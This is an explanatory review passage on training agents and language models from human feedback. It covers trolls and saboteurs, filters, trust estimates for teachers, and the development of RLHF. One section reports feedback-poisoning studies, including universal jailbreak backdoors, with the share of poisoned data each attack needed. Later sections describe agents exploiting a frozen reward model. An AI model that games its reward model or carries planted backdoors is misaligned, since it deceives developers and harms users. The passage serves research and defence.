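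Someone who insults a chatbot doesn't necessarily give it false feedback. In the adversarial conversations, paid workers approved of 81% of the messages that users had liked, 77% of those with no feedback, and only 36% of those that users had marked as off topic. The users' feedback still tended to agree with the workers' judgments, although likes were less informative than in ordinary conversations. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback was probably genuine. A developer who discarded everything from rude users would lose a lot of honest feedback.

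### How well can a filter remove trolls?

Ju and colleagues tested several filters on their simulated users, all of which compare each person's labels with a model's predictions. One filter trains a model on some of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and removes messages whose labels contradict the predictions. Others add up the evidence about each user, since a troll usually misbehaves more than once.

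The researchers also tested "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only offensive messages that were hard to recognise, and marked all of them safe. The table gives the model's error rate when half the users were trolls, except in the first column of results:

| Defence | No trolls | Trolls who reverse labels | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Reverse suspicious labels | 6% | 23% | 11% | 29% |
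| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Blend labels with the model's predictions | 4% | 24% | 19% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users and messages | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Judge messages partly by the user's other messages | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages eliminated most of the damage from trolls who reversed their labels. Removing every message from a suspicious user worked less well because even these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly. Perfect removal still left an error rate of 8%, twice the rate without trolls, because the model had less data to learn from.

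No filter worked better against gaslight trolls than leaving the data unfiltered, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because nobody had labelled such messages correctly, so the filters had nothing to compare the false labels with. The filter that removed suspicious messages caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of what it removed was good data. As with the vote above, false lessons are hardest to resist in situations that nobody else teaches.

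These experiments simulated only about twenty users at a time, and trolls are unlikely to make up exactly half of real users. But judging people by their other messages also worked better on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 users.

The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues filtered the real feedback. They trained reward models to predict whether paid workers would call a message good:

| Training data | Accuracy |
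|---|---|
| Public feedback | 80.7% |
| Public feedback after removing suspicious users | 82.0% |
| Labels from paid workers | 88.8% |
| Paid workers and filtered public feedback | 89.2% |

Paying people helped far more than filtering the public's feedback, even though there were about 23,000 paid labels and 94,000 public ones. The comparison favours the paid workers, because other paid workers supplied the correct answers for the test. Adding the filtered public feedback to the paid labels lowered accuracy on a separate test of recognising unsafe messages from 90.4% to 87.6%.

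### When the outlier is honest

Filters like these treat anyone who often disagrees with the model as careless or hostile. But the model learns mostly from the majority, so people with unusual needs or tastes will disagree with it too.

Suppose a developer removes every player who contradicts the model more than 20% of the time. This filter would remove a colour-blind player who punishes the village guard for using red and green signals, and so might disagree with the model 25% of the time. It would miss a saboteur who hides one malicious lesson among 49 honest ones, because they disagree only 2% of the time. Lowering the threshold below 2% to catch the saboteur would also remove nearly everyone with unusual views and most people who make ordinary mistakes.

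The problem can grow with each update. Once the filter removes the colour-blind players, the next model has fewer examples of what they want, so it will predict their feedback less accurately and they will look even more suspicious. Ju and colleagues did not study repeated rounds of learning, and say it is unknown whether errors would build up or correct themselves.

Even in a controlled test, filters discard a lot of good data. When trolls reversed their labels, only 54% of the data that Ju and colleagues' best filter removed was bad. If people from one group are more likely to disagree with the model, a disproportionate share of the good data discarded will be theirs.

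A developer could instead investigate disagreement, perhaps by asking the player why they gave the signal or checking whether many new accounts gave the same one within an hour. Giving minorities extra weight is riskier, because a method that favours whoever is worst off also rewards people who pretend to be worst off.

### How much hostile feedback can change a language model?

Researchers have tested the effects of malicious teachers more thoroughly on language models than on game agents. Their results don't give a single safe percentage, because the answer depends on what the attacker wants to change and how the developer trains the model.

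Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated dishonest annotators who wanted a model to behave harmfully only in circumstances they had chosen. False preferences in 0.5% of the data, or 212 examples, reduced a reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers in those circumstances from 75% to 44%. Changing the final language model took about 5%, which would be roughly 2,100 examples. The annotators could mislabel the answers they saw, but not the new answers the model produced during later training. Smaller amounts were enough when the attack concerned one narrow topic or the model trained on the data for longer.

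Other experiments also found that hostile preferences could change a model's behaviour, but not reliably. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), hostile preferences changed what the final model said about a chosen subject in 18 of 24 cases. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that two models trained on data with 10% hostile preferences learned to favour the attacker's answer for nearly all the hostile examples, but the preference carried over only partly when the models wrote answers to new questions.

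The number of hostile signals may matter more than their share. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated hostile users who could rate a model's answers but had no other access to its training. On multiple-choice questions about false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time. The researchers think the ordinary ratings offered little protection because they concerned other subjects and so didn't contradict the hostile ones.

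The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. It mostly gave its usual answers about invented creatures and financial news, even when 40% of the ratings were hostile. When half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, 16% of its answers were false. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers when 10% of the ratings were hostile. Hillel and colleagues suggest that encouraging something a model already does is easier than replacing what it knows. A second training method had a much smaller effect on multiple-choice questions, about 11%. The main experiments used a small open model, so they don't show how well a company's safeguards would work.

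Theoretical work is somewhat more reassuring. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis which found that an attacker may need to add many false preferences to mislead this kind of training. This may be consistent with the experiments if changing a model's general behaviour takes far more false feedback than changing one narrow part of it.

### Defences and what they cost

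Developers can rely less on any one filter by limiting who can teach, how much each teacher can teach and when the lessons take effect.

A rate limit caps the number of signals each account can give. This stops one determined person from dominating a shared agent, but it restricts enthusiasts too. A limit of 50 responses would have discarded more than nine-tenths of User M's feedback to Cobot, although M was teaching sincerely. A rate limit also does little against a crowd like the one that attacked Tay, because four accounts giving one false signal each can decide a rarely taught case.

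Vetting teachers costs money and makes the group less like the public. It also doesn't exclude a dishonest insider, the kind of attacker Rando and Tramèr simulated. They suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. In a game, the person judging the agent then couldn't choose the situation, so a lone saboteur would find it much harder to target a rare one. But honest players couldn't deliberately expose a weakness they had found in the agent and correct it themselves. Ju and colleagues also mention letting trusted users police the others, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism, but someone then has to choose and supervise those users.

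Delayed updates give the developer time to inspect feedback before the agent learns from it. Meta trained BlenderBot 3 in large batches and never updated it live. Delay also keeps pranksters from seeing an immediate result. But honest teachers need to see how the agent responds to adjust their next lesson. One compromise is to let a private copy learn immediately and delay only the lessons that will reach other players.

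Before releasing an update, a developer can test it on situations for which trusted people have supplied the right answers. This should catch crude sabotage, but a targeted attack can pass. Rando and Tramèr's reward models remained accurate on ordinary examples even when 10% of their training data was poisoned. In one of Hillel and colleagues' experiments, a model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9% after it learned to choose false claims 97% of the time. The trusted examples therefore have to include rare situations, which somebody must think of in advance.

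Some developers can train without human judgements. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a program calculates a model's rewards by fixed rules, there are no human preferences for an attacker to corrupt. A game's score can serve as this kind of reward for an agent, as long as players can't manipulate the score. But a guard that learned only from the number of raiders it kept out would never learn whether the villagers wanted it to admit late travellers.

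If an attack succeeds, the developer can restore an earlier version of the agent. This also erases everything honest players have taught it since then, and the developer has to know when the false lessons began. If the developer recorded who gave each signal, they can retrain the agent without the attackers' feedback and keep the rest. That takes more computation and requires storing a detailed history of every player's behaviour.

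## Can a learner tell which teachers to trust?

A record of who gave each signal is useful before an attack as well as after one. An agent can use it to give more weight to teachers who are usually right. But the agent is learning the task from these same teachers, so it often has no known correct answers to compare their signals with.

### Reading a signal as a vote

The usual starting point is policy shaping, the method for which Griffith and colleagues defined consistency. It treats each signal as a vote on whether an action was right. For each action in each state, the agent counts the approvals, subtracts the disapprovals and calls the result Δ. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback, the probability that it is right is now

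P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For a teacher with a consistency (C) of 0.8, one approval gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. An approval and a disapproval cancel out. If C is 0.6, three approvals give only 0.77, and if C is 0.5 the probability is always 0.5, so the agent ignores a teacher who is guessing. The designer doesn't have to decide how many points an approval is worth.

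The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those it learned from playing. Suppose its own experience gives probabilities of 0.6 for moving up and 0.4 for moving right, while the votes give 0.2 for up and 0.8 for right. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the agent goes right 73% of the time (0.32/0.44).

Griffith and colleagues tested this in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. They compared it with action biasing, one of the best of Knox and Stone's methods for combining a teacher with the score. In this table, 0 is the result of an agent with no teacher and 1 is the highest possible:

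| Simulated teacher | Pac-Man, policy shaping | Pac-Man, action biasing | Frogger, policy shaping | Frogger, action biasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every move, always right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Judges half the moves, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Judges every move, right 55% of the time | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Judges a tenth of the moves, always right | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

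Policy shaping usually did better, and it never did noticeably worse than having no teacher. But the researchers had given the agent the teacher's true consistency. When they gave it 0.55 for a teacher whose true consistency was 0.8, it learned little more than an untaught agent. Giving it 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but this is risky in general because the formula then treats a single approval as proof.

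In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) found that feedback from people helped agents more than feedback from a simulated teacher. They had 26 volunteers judge recorded moves in Pac-Man and set C to 0.7 for everyone. On one board, agents averaged 462 points with the volunteers' feedback, 444 with the simulated teacher's and 426 with none. On a harder board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated teacher knew only one way to win and rejected the others, while the volunteers approved of several good strategies.

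The volunteers' feedback also depended on their instructions. The researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, then showed everyone mirror images of the same videos. The averages for that half were only 447 and 371. C therefore depends partly on the instructions, and a developer who changes them may have to measure it again.

Cederborg and colleagues point out another weakness. The formula treats every signal as independent, but someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. If C is 0.7 and a teacher wrongly approves the same move five times, the agent becomes 99% sure that the move is right.

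### Three teachers who disagree

Feedback from several teachers is easier to combine using odds, the probability that an action is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Each approval multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), and each disapproval divides them by the same number.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have watched an agent make a move. Ana says it was good, and Ben and Cal say it was bad:

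| Teacher | True consistency | Signal | Effect on the odds if everyone's C is assumed to be 0.8 | Effect with the true C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | Good | × 4 | × 9 |
| Ben | 0.6 | Bad | ÷ 4 | ÷ 1.5 |
| Cal | 0.2 | Bad | ÷ 4 | × 4 |

If the agent assumes that every teacher has a consistency of 0.8, it calculates a 0.20 probability that the move is right. If it uses the teachers' true consistencies, the probability is 0.96.

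Without Cal's signal, the probability would be 0.86. Cal's disapproval raises it substantially because Cal is wrong four times out of five. An agent that knows a teacher is always wrong can learn as much from that teacher as from one it knows is always right. Ben is more honest than Cal but less useful. It would take six people like Ben, making their mistakes independently, to outvote Ana.

### Estimating consistency during learning

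Nobody hands the agent a table of true consistencies, so it has to estimate them. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended policy shaping to do this while the agent plays. For each teacher and each action they have judged, the agent does the following:

1. It starts with C = 0.5, so the teacher's signals count for nothing.
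2. It works out the probability that the action is right, using its own experience of the game and the teacher's signals at the current value of C.
3. It uses that probability to mark the teacher. If the action is 90% likely to be right, each approval counts as 0.9 of a correct signal and each disapproval as 0.1.
4. It takes the share of correct signals as the new C, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the value settles.

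The agent then averages the results over the situations it meets, which gives one consistency for each teacher.

Suppose it is choosing between left and right, and its own play suggests that left is right with a probability of 0.9. Cal has approved of going left once and disapproved four times. The first estimate of Cal's consistency is

(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) / 5 = 0.26

When a teacher with a C of 0.26 mostly disapproves of an action, that disapproval is evidence for the action, so the probability that left is correct rises to 0.995. Marking Cal again gives a C of 0.20.

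This works only because the agent has learned something from the game's own reward. If its experience had suggested a probability of 0.1 for going left, Cal's estimated consistency from the same five signals would have been 0.74 in the first round and 0.80 in the second. If its experience had favored neither move, the estimate would have stayed at 0.5 in every round.

Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five Pac-Man grid with eight simulated teachers, whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each teacher judged about a fifth of the moves. The estimates of consistency all converged on the true values, and the agent learned faster than one without teachers or one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every teacher. In separate tests with one teacher at a time, a teacher with a consistency of 0.2 helped about as much as one with 0.8. Wrongly assuming a consistency of 0.8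 severely harmed the agent's performance.

### Trust without a score

Many games give the agent too little reward to check its teachers against. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, designed a system for this case. It trusts teachers according to how often they agree with the group's verdict:

trust = (agreements + 1) / (agreements + disagreements + 2)

A new teacher starts with a trust score of 0.5, and one who has agreed with the group eight times and disagreed twice has a score of 0.75. An agreement counts for less than 1 if the group was unsure. At first, the system weights each teacher's vote by their trust score and adds up the votes. As it gathers evidence, it gradually switches to multiplying odds, which makes better use of the trust scores but works badly when they are unreliable.

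In simulations, 50 teachers helped an agent answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with about five responding to each. The system was almost always more accurate than a plain majority vote, and its advantage grew as the teachers became more unequal. Plain voting was slightly better only when every teacher was equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time, because any differences in how much the system trusted them were then noise.

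Five simulated teachers then trained an agent to cross a ten-by-ten grid with cliffs. When the teachers' average reliability was 0.7, the agent got about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with a single teacher.

Part of the improvement came from asking the teachers to judge some moves again. The system stores the group's verdict on each move so that it can reuse it, but the less certain the verdict, the more likely the system is to ask for new opinions. Without these repeat requests, a wrong verdict could trap the agent in a loop, and training took almost twice as many steps when the teachers' average reliability was below 0.8. Asking after every move required about ten times as much feedback and gave worse results over most of the reliability range, because new opinions sometimes overturned correct verdicts.

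### Fifty people and fifty reward models

Evidence from simulated teachers is limited because their mistakes usually follow the rules that the learning method assumes. *Pref-GUIDE* instead used ratings that 50 people gave in the GUIDE study. It examines what happens after the person leaves and a reward model has to replace their ratings.

Its first step deals with changing standards. The method compares all 45 pairs among ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings of 0.20 and 0.35 become "the second was better", while 0.20 and 0.25 become a tie.

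It then trains a separate reward model on each person's comparisons. An agent can continue learning from its own teacher's model alone, or the method can average the votes of all 50 models on each pair of clips. If 35 models favor one clip and 15 the other, the new label records a moderate preference instead of a clear win. The method then trains a final reward model on these labels.

The agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. With the 15 people who scored highest on GUIDE's cognitive tests, individual models beat GUIDE's original method in all three games. With all 50 people, the individual models did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, because some people's ratings were too noisy to learn from alone. Voting did best of the three methods with both groups. In the treasure hunt and Hide-and-Seek, it also beat rewards that experts had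 designed by hand.

Part of the benefit came from keeping people's data separate until the vote. A single model trained on everybody's comparisons did better in Bowling but worse in the other two games, where people's labels for similar behaviour conflicted. Recording only the winner of each vote also worked less well than recording the margin.

*Pref-GUIDE* gives each person's model an equal vote and doesn't estimate anyone's reliability. The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group, and their models cast between 29.0% and 30.0% of the winning votes, depending on the game. The models of the 15 people with the highest scores cast between 29.9% and 31.0%. Methods that infer trust from agreement would have rated these two groups almost the same on average, even though the groups had trained agents of different quality. Individuals within each group may have differed more.

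### Choosing what to ask and whom

An agent can also make better use of its teachers by choosing its questions. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), the agent decides separately which behaviour to ask about and which teacher should judge it.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes an agent that, after each episode, asks a crowd about only the moves it is least sure of, while still estimating each teacher's consistency. The agent scores its uncertainty about each move from 0 to 1. If there are four possible moves, the score is highest when a move has a 25% chance of being the best, because the agent then knows nothing about it. The score is 0.81 at 50% and 0.22 at 90%.

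The researchers simulated four teachers, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, for three simple games. In Pac-Man, an agent scored 547 on a measure of learning speed without teachers, 632 with random questions and 661 with chosen questions. In a taxi game, choosing the questions made almost no difference (209.2 against 209.8), perhaps because there were many good routes and no single decision mattered much. In a frozen lake game, choosing the questions helped most on the map with the most bottlenecks.

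They also tried a more serious task, controlling blood sugar in three simulated people with diabetes, with five simulated teachers. The table gives the percentage of time that blood sugar stayed in the healthy range during training:

| Simulated patient | No teachers | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

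Most of the improvement came from having teachers at all, but choosing the questions added another five to eight percentage points.

The obvious way to choose a teacher is to ask the most reliable one. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, show that this can be a mistake even when every teacher costs the same. They use the model of choice from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a number β describes how reliably someone picks the better of two options:

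probability of picking the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in value))

Suppose an agent can take a coin worth 2 or gamble on a 50% chance of a treasure. It should gamble only if the treasure is worth more than 4, so knowing that the treasure is better than the coin isn't enough. When choosing between the treasure itself and the coin, a near-perfect teacher with β = 50 picks the treasure every time, whether it is worth 3 or 6. A teacher with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time if it is worth 3 and 88% of the time if it is worth 6. The agent can therefore learn from the noisier teacher's mistakes how close the two options are in value.

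A real person asked the same question twenty times will probably remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide this information. The agent might have to disguise the question or ask many similar people.

Freedman and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated problems in which an agent recommends conferences to a student. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent could recommend a conference or ask one of three simulated professors which of two kinds of paper was more relevant. One professor answered at random, one almost at random, and one was nearly always right. The agent that planned when and whom to ask earned more reward than agents that asked for a fixed period and then stopped. When the professor was chosen at random, the agent typically failed to find the best conference.

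The method needs each teacher's β. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it from a teacher's answers to one repeated comparison, but the agent must already know which option is better. They also warn that education or cultural background could bias the estimates, so that the agent rarely asks some groups. If the agent stops asking a group, it gets no new answers from them to correct its estimates.

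### When the majority is wrong

Suppose three teachers always want an agent to cross a river by the bridge and two always want it to use the ford. Either the bridge is better and the two teachers who favor the ford are contrary, or the ford is better and the three who favor the bridge are contrary. Both explanations fit the signals equally well, so more signals of the same kind wouldn't help the learner choose between them.

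Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, analyse this problem in a method that learns a reward model and a trust value for each teacher together. The probability that a teacher prefers clip A to clip B depends on

trust × (reward of A − reward of B)

A positive trust value means the agent uses the teacher's answers as given, zero means it ignores them, and a negative value means it reverses them. If every reward and every trust value changes sign, their product stays the same, so the agent can't tell from the data which version is true. An agent that maximises the wrong version of the reward will seek out the worst behaviour it can find.

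The method avoids this problem by assuming that reliable teachers outnumber hostile ones. When that was true, it found the right version in about 99% of synthetic tests. In four simulated control tasks where some teachers gave reversed answers, it also outperformed methods that treat all teachers as equally reliable or filter individual comparisons.

Guo and colleagues' system also assumes that more than half of the teachers are better than chance. If three of five new teachers collude, they win the first vote by three to two. Under the system's formulas, trust in each colluder then rises to 0.55, while trust in each honest teacher falls to 0.45. After three such votes, the figures are 0.66 and 0.34, and the system treats an honest teacher's disapproval partly as a recommendation. Three teachers who sincerely shared a misconception would produce the same votes.

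Erskine and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their agent starts with an estimate that every teacher is about 90% consistent, and gives that estimate as much weight as 100 checked signals. If a teacher's real consistency is 30%, the agent would have to check 200 signals against the right answers before its estimate fell to 50%. This protects honest teachers from a few unlucky signals, but it also means the agent trusts a saboteur for a long time.

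Trusted answers solve much of this problem. The two explanations of the river crossing predict opposite preferences, so the developer could choose between them using one comparison whose answer is certain. Five questions with known answers would usually expose a teacher like Cal, who would get three or more right only 6% of the time. Distinguishing Ben from someone who is guessing would take a hundred or more questions.

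A developer can instead check teachers against the game's score, as Yamagata and colleagues did, provided that the score measures what the developer wants. If it doesn't, the agent will learn to distrust people who ask for anything the score leaves out. Neither kind of check protects against a saboteur who is honest whenever the answer can be checked.

### One score for each person

Suppose a teacher is right about driving 95% of the time and about combat 25% of the time, and comments on each equally often. Their average consistency is 0.6, which is wrong for both. An agent using this average multiplies the odds that a move is good by 1.5 whenever the teacher approves of it. Approval should instead multiply the odds by 19 for a driving move and divide them by 3 for a combat move.

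*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more realistic model, in which the chance of a mistake depends on the two pieces of behaviour the teacher is comparing. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating consistency separately for groups of situations, which could reveal a teacher who is unreliable only in some of them. But each estimate would then rest on fewer signals. If a teacher gives 100 signals spread evenly across ten groups, each group has only ten, which is too few to distinguish a consistency of 0.6 from guessing.

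Differences in taste are harder to handle, because more data makes the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose 30 players want a cautious companion and 20 want a bold one, and each gives signals that match their own taste 90% of the time. An agent that looks for one right answer will conclude that caution is correct and estimate the bold players' consistency at 0.1. Each time one of them praises a daring charge, the agent will become more certain that charging is wrong, which is worse for the bold players than being ignored.

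Freedman and colleagues say their method is for teachers who share the same values. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate the reliability of people who judge a language model's answers. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary of conflicting opinions, not an objectively correct answer. Their method gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable people disagree, though an evenly split comparison still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. This makes the model less confident about matters of taste, but it still learns a single preference even where people may hold two different ones.

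A developer can sometimes tell differences in taste from mistakes by looking at the pattern of disagreement. The bold players agree with one another, and presumably agree with the cautious players that falling off a cliff is bad, while a careless player disagrees with everyone roughly at random. But a coordinated group of saboteurs could look exactly like the bold players, so the developer may have to ask people for their reasons. If the agent keeps a separate policy for each person, as Cobot did, the developer does not have to decide who is right, but a player who gives only a few signals gets no help from what the others have taught.

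## How does RLHF differ from live training in a game?

When a player presses a punishment key during live training, the agent can change its next move. When people train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually compare answers it has already written, and the chatbot changes only after a reward model has learned to predict their choices. RLHF is best known from language models, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers originally developed it for simulated robots and Atari games.

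### Nine hundred hours of play

Christiano and colleagues wanted people to teach agents that need far more practice than anyone could watch. Each of their Atari agents played for 50 million steps, which would take more than 900 hours at normal speed. People compared 5,500 pairs of 1.7-second clips per game, so they saw about five hours of play at most.

A reward model stood in for them the rest of the time. Three processes ran side by side:

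1. The agent played, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to collect more of the reward that the model predicted.
2. The program took pairs of clips from the agent's play and asked a person which was better.
3. The reward model trained on the answers. In the Atari games it used only the latest 3,000, so that it kept up with the agent's current behaviour.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of play and adds up the numbers over a clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, then

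probability that a person prefers A = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each clip's chance of being chosen depends only on the gap between the totals. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the clip with the higher total a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Chess rating systems use a similar formula to turn the gap between two players' ratings into their chances of winning.

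People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. With this correction, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 71%, and the probability can't exceed 95%, however large the gap.

Suppose the model gives one clip a total of 1.5 and another a total of 0.5, and the person prefers the second. Ignoring the correction, the model gave that choice a probability of 27%. Training raises the total for the chosen clip and lowers the other, in proportion to the remaining 73%. If the person had preferred the first clip, the adjustment would have been in proportion to 27%. Answers that the model rated as unlikely therefore change it most, including those that are unlikely because they are mistakes.

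A choice between clips doesn't show which moment made one of them better. The reward model learns this from many comparisons, giving higher rewards to moments that keep appearing in the preferred clips. But the teacher no longer has to react while the agent plays, so the designer doesn't need the assumptions about reaction delay that TAMER and COACH make.

### Who looks ahead?

In TAMER, the teacher considers the future consequences of the agent's actions. Christiano and colleagues left this to the agent, which maximised the sum of predicted rewards with a discount factor of 0.99. They told their contractors, "Only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip", and asked them not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

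That could have brought back the endless loops that Knox and Stone found. The Bradley–Terry formula adds to the danger. Adding 1 to the reward for every moment leaves its predictions unchanged if the clips are equally long, but would give an agent a strong reason to keep an episode going.

Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to average zero and joined each game's episodes into one continuous run. They said they joined the episodes because the end of an episode often reveals that something has gone wrong, and they wanted the agent to learn this only from people. Joining them also meant that the agent could not gain reward by delaying the end of an episode.

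### Real people and a perfect labeller

Christiano and colleagues' results with a simulated labeller, which answered every comparison according to the true score, show how well the method works without human error. With 3,300 of its answers, the agent matched or nearly matched one that learned from the score itself in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q*bert, the agent learned more slowly but eventually came close. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved a lot but never caught up.

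Real people usually did as well as the simulated labeller or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggest that the human contractors made mistakes and that different contractors were inconsistent when judging the same agent. The contractors also worked at an uneven rate, so many of their answers could concern a narrow range of situations.

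The worst result was in Q*bert, where agents with human teachers never got past the first level. Short clips of that game can be confusing. Longer clips give more context, and the agent learned more from each one but less per second of footage.

In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on contractors' answers beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the score. Points come from passing other cars, which an agent rarely manages by chance, but the contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. The results with real people come from a single run per game, so small differences mean little, but they are good evidence that the method works with ordinary contractors. The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

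The timing of the answers also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, agents in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and nobody corrected it once the agent began to play differently.

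### Adding demonstrations

An agent that starts from random play may never do anything worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore had the agent first imitate a professional game tester. It then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly made by a simulated labeller.

The demonstrations helped most in games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone, because in most pairs neither clip showed the agent scoring. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

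Comparisons can let an agent outperform the tester who demonstrated the game. The tester lost at Pong by an average of 8 points, while an agent trained on both demonstrations and comparisons won by 19 and also beat the tester at Enduro. With about 1,000 comparisons, agents outperformed pure imitation in seven of the nine games, but in most games they still scored far below the tester.

However, training could suffer when the demonstrator missed a good strategy. The best way to play Breakout is to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it, but the tester never did this. In some experiments the program automatically ranked the tester's clips above the agent's early ones, which made the results in Breakout worse.

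Ibarz and colleagues also used real contractors, who mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons. Random errors at that rate did little damage in most games but seriously harmed learning in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors could do just as much harm when they tried to help. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

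They also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements, much like the virtual dogs that never went into the house.

### When nobody updates the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward models from their successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. This did not work significantly better than the original runs in any game, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found behaviour that earned too much reward from the model, so their predicted reward rose sharply while their actual score fell.

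A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips it was trained on. If it badly overrates one behaviour in a thousand, a test on ordinary clips will barely reveal the error, but an agent trained to maximise reward will find that behaviour and repeat it. While people are still comparing clips, they soon see the behaviour and can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance under those conditions, but they saw persistent exploitation only after the feedback had stopped.

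### From clips to written answers

Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied RLHF to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to copy them. This is behavioural cloning, with about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. A reward model learned to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.
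3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn a higher score from the reward model.

In RLHF, an episode is a single answer, in which the model receives a prompt, writes a reply and gets one score for the whole reply. It can't walk in circles to collect praise repeatedly, as a game agent can, but it can still exploit the reward model.

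Christiano and colleagues had kept people comparing clips throughout training. Ouyang and colleagues could also repeat the last two steps with fresh comparisons, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only copied examples. They relied partly on a penalty for straying from the starting model, which was the model at the end of step 1:

score = reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

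Here β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to a teacher's skill. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, so the penalty for that answer is 2.3β. Under this rule, the model does best by multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model answers a question directly 10% of the time and evasively 90% of the time. The reward model rates the direct answer 2 points higher, and the penalty weight β is 0.5. The odds of a direct answer rise by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, which raises its probability from 10% to 86%. With β at 1, it would reach only 45%. A strong penalty limits how much the model can exploit the reward model's errors, but also how much it can learn from the reward model's correct ratings.

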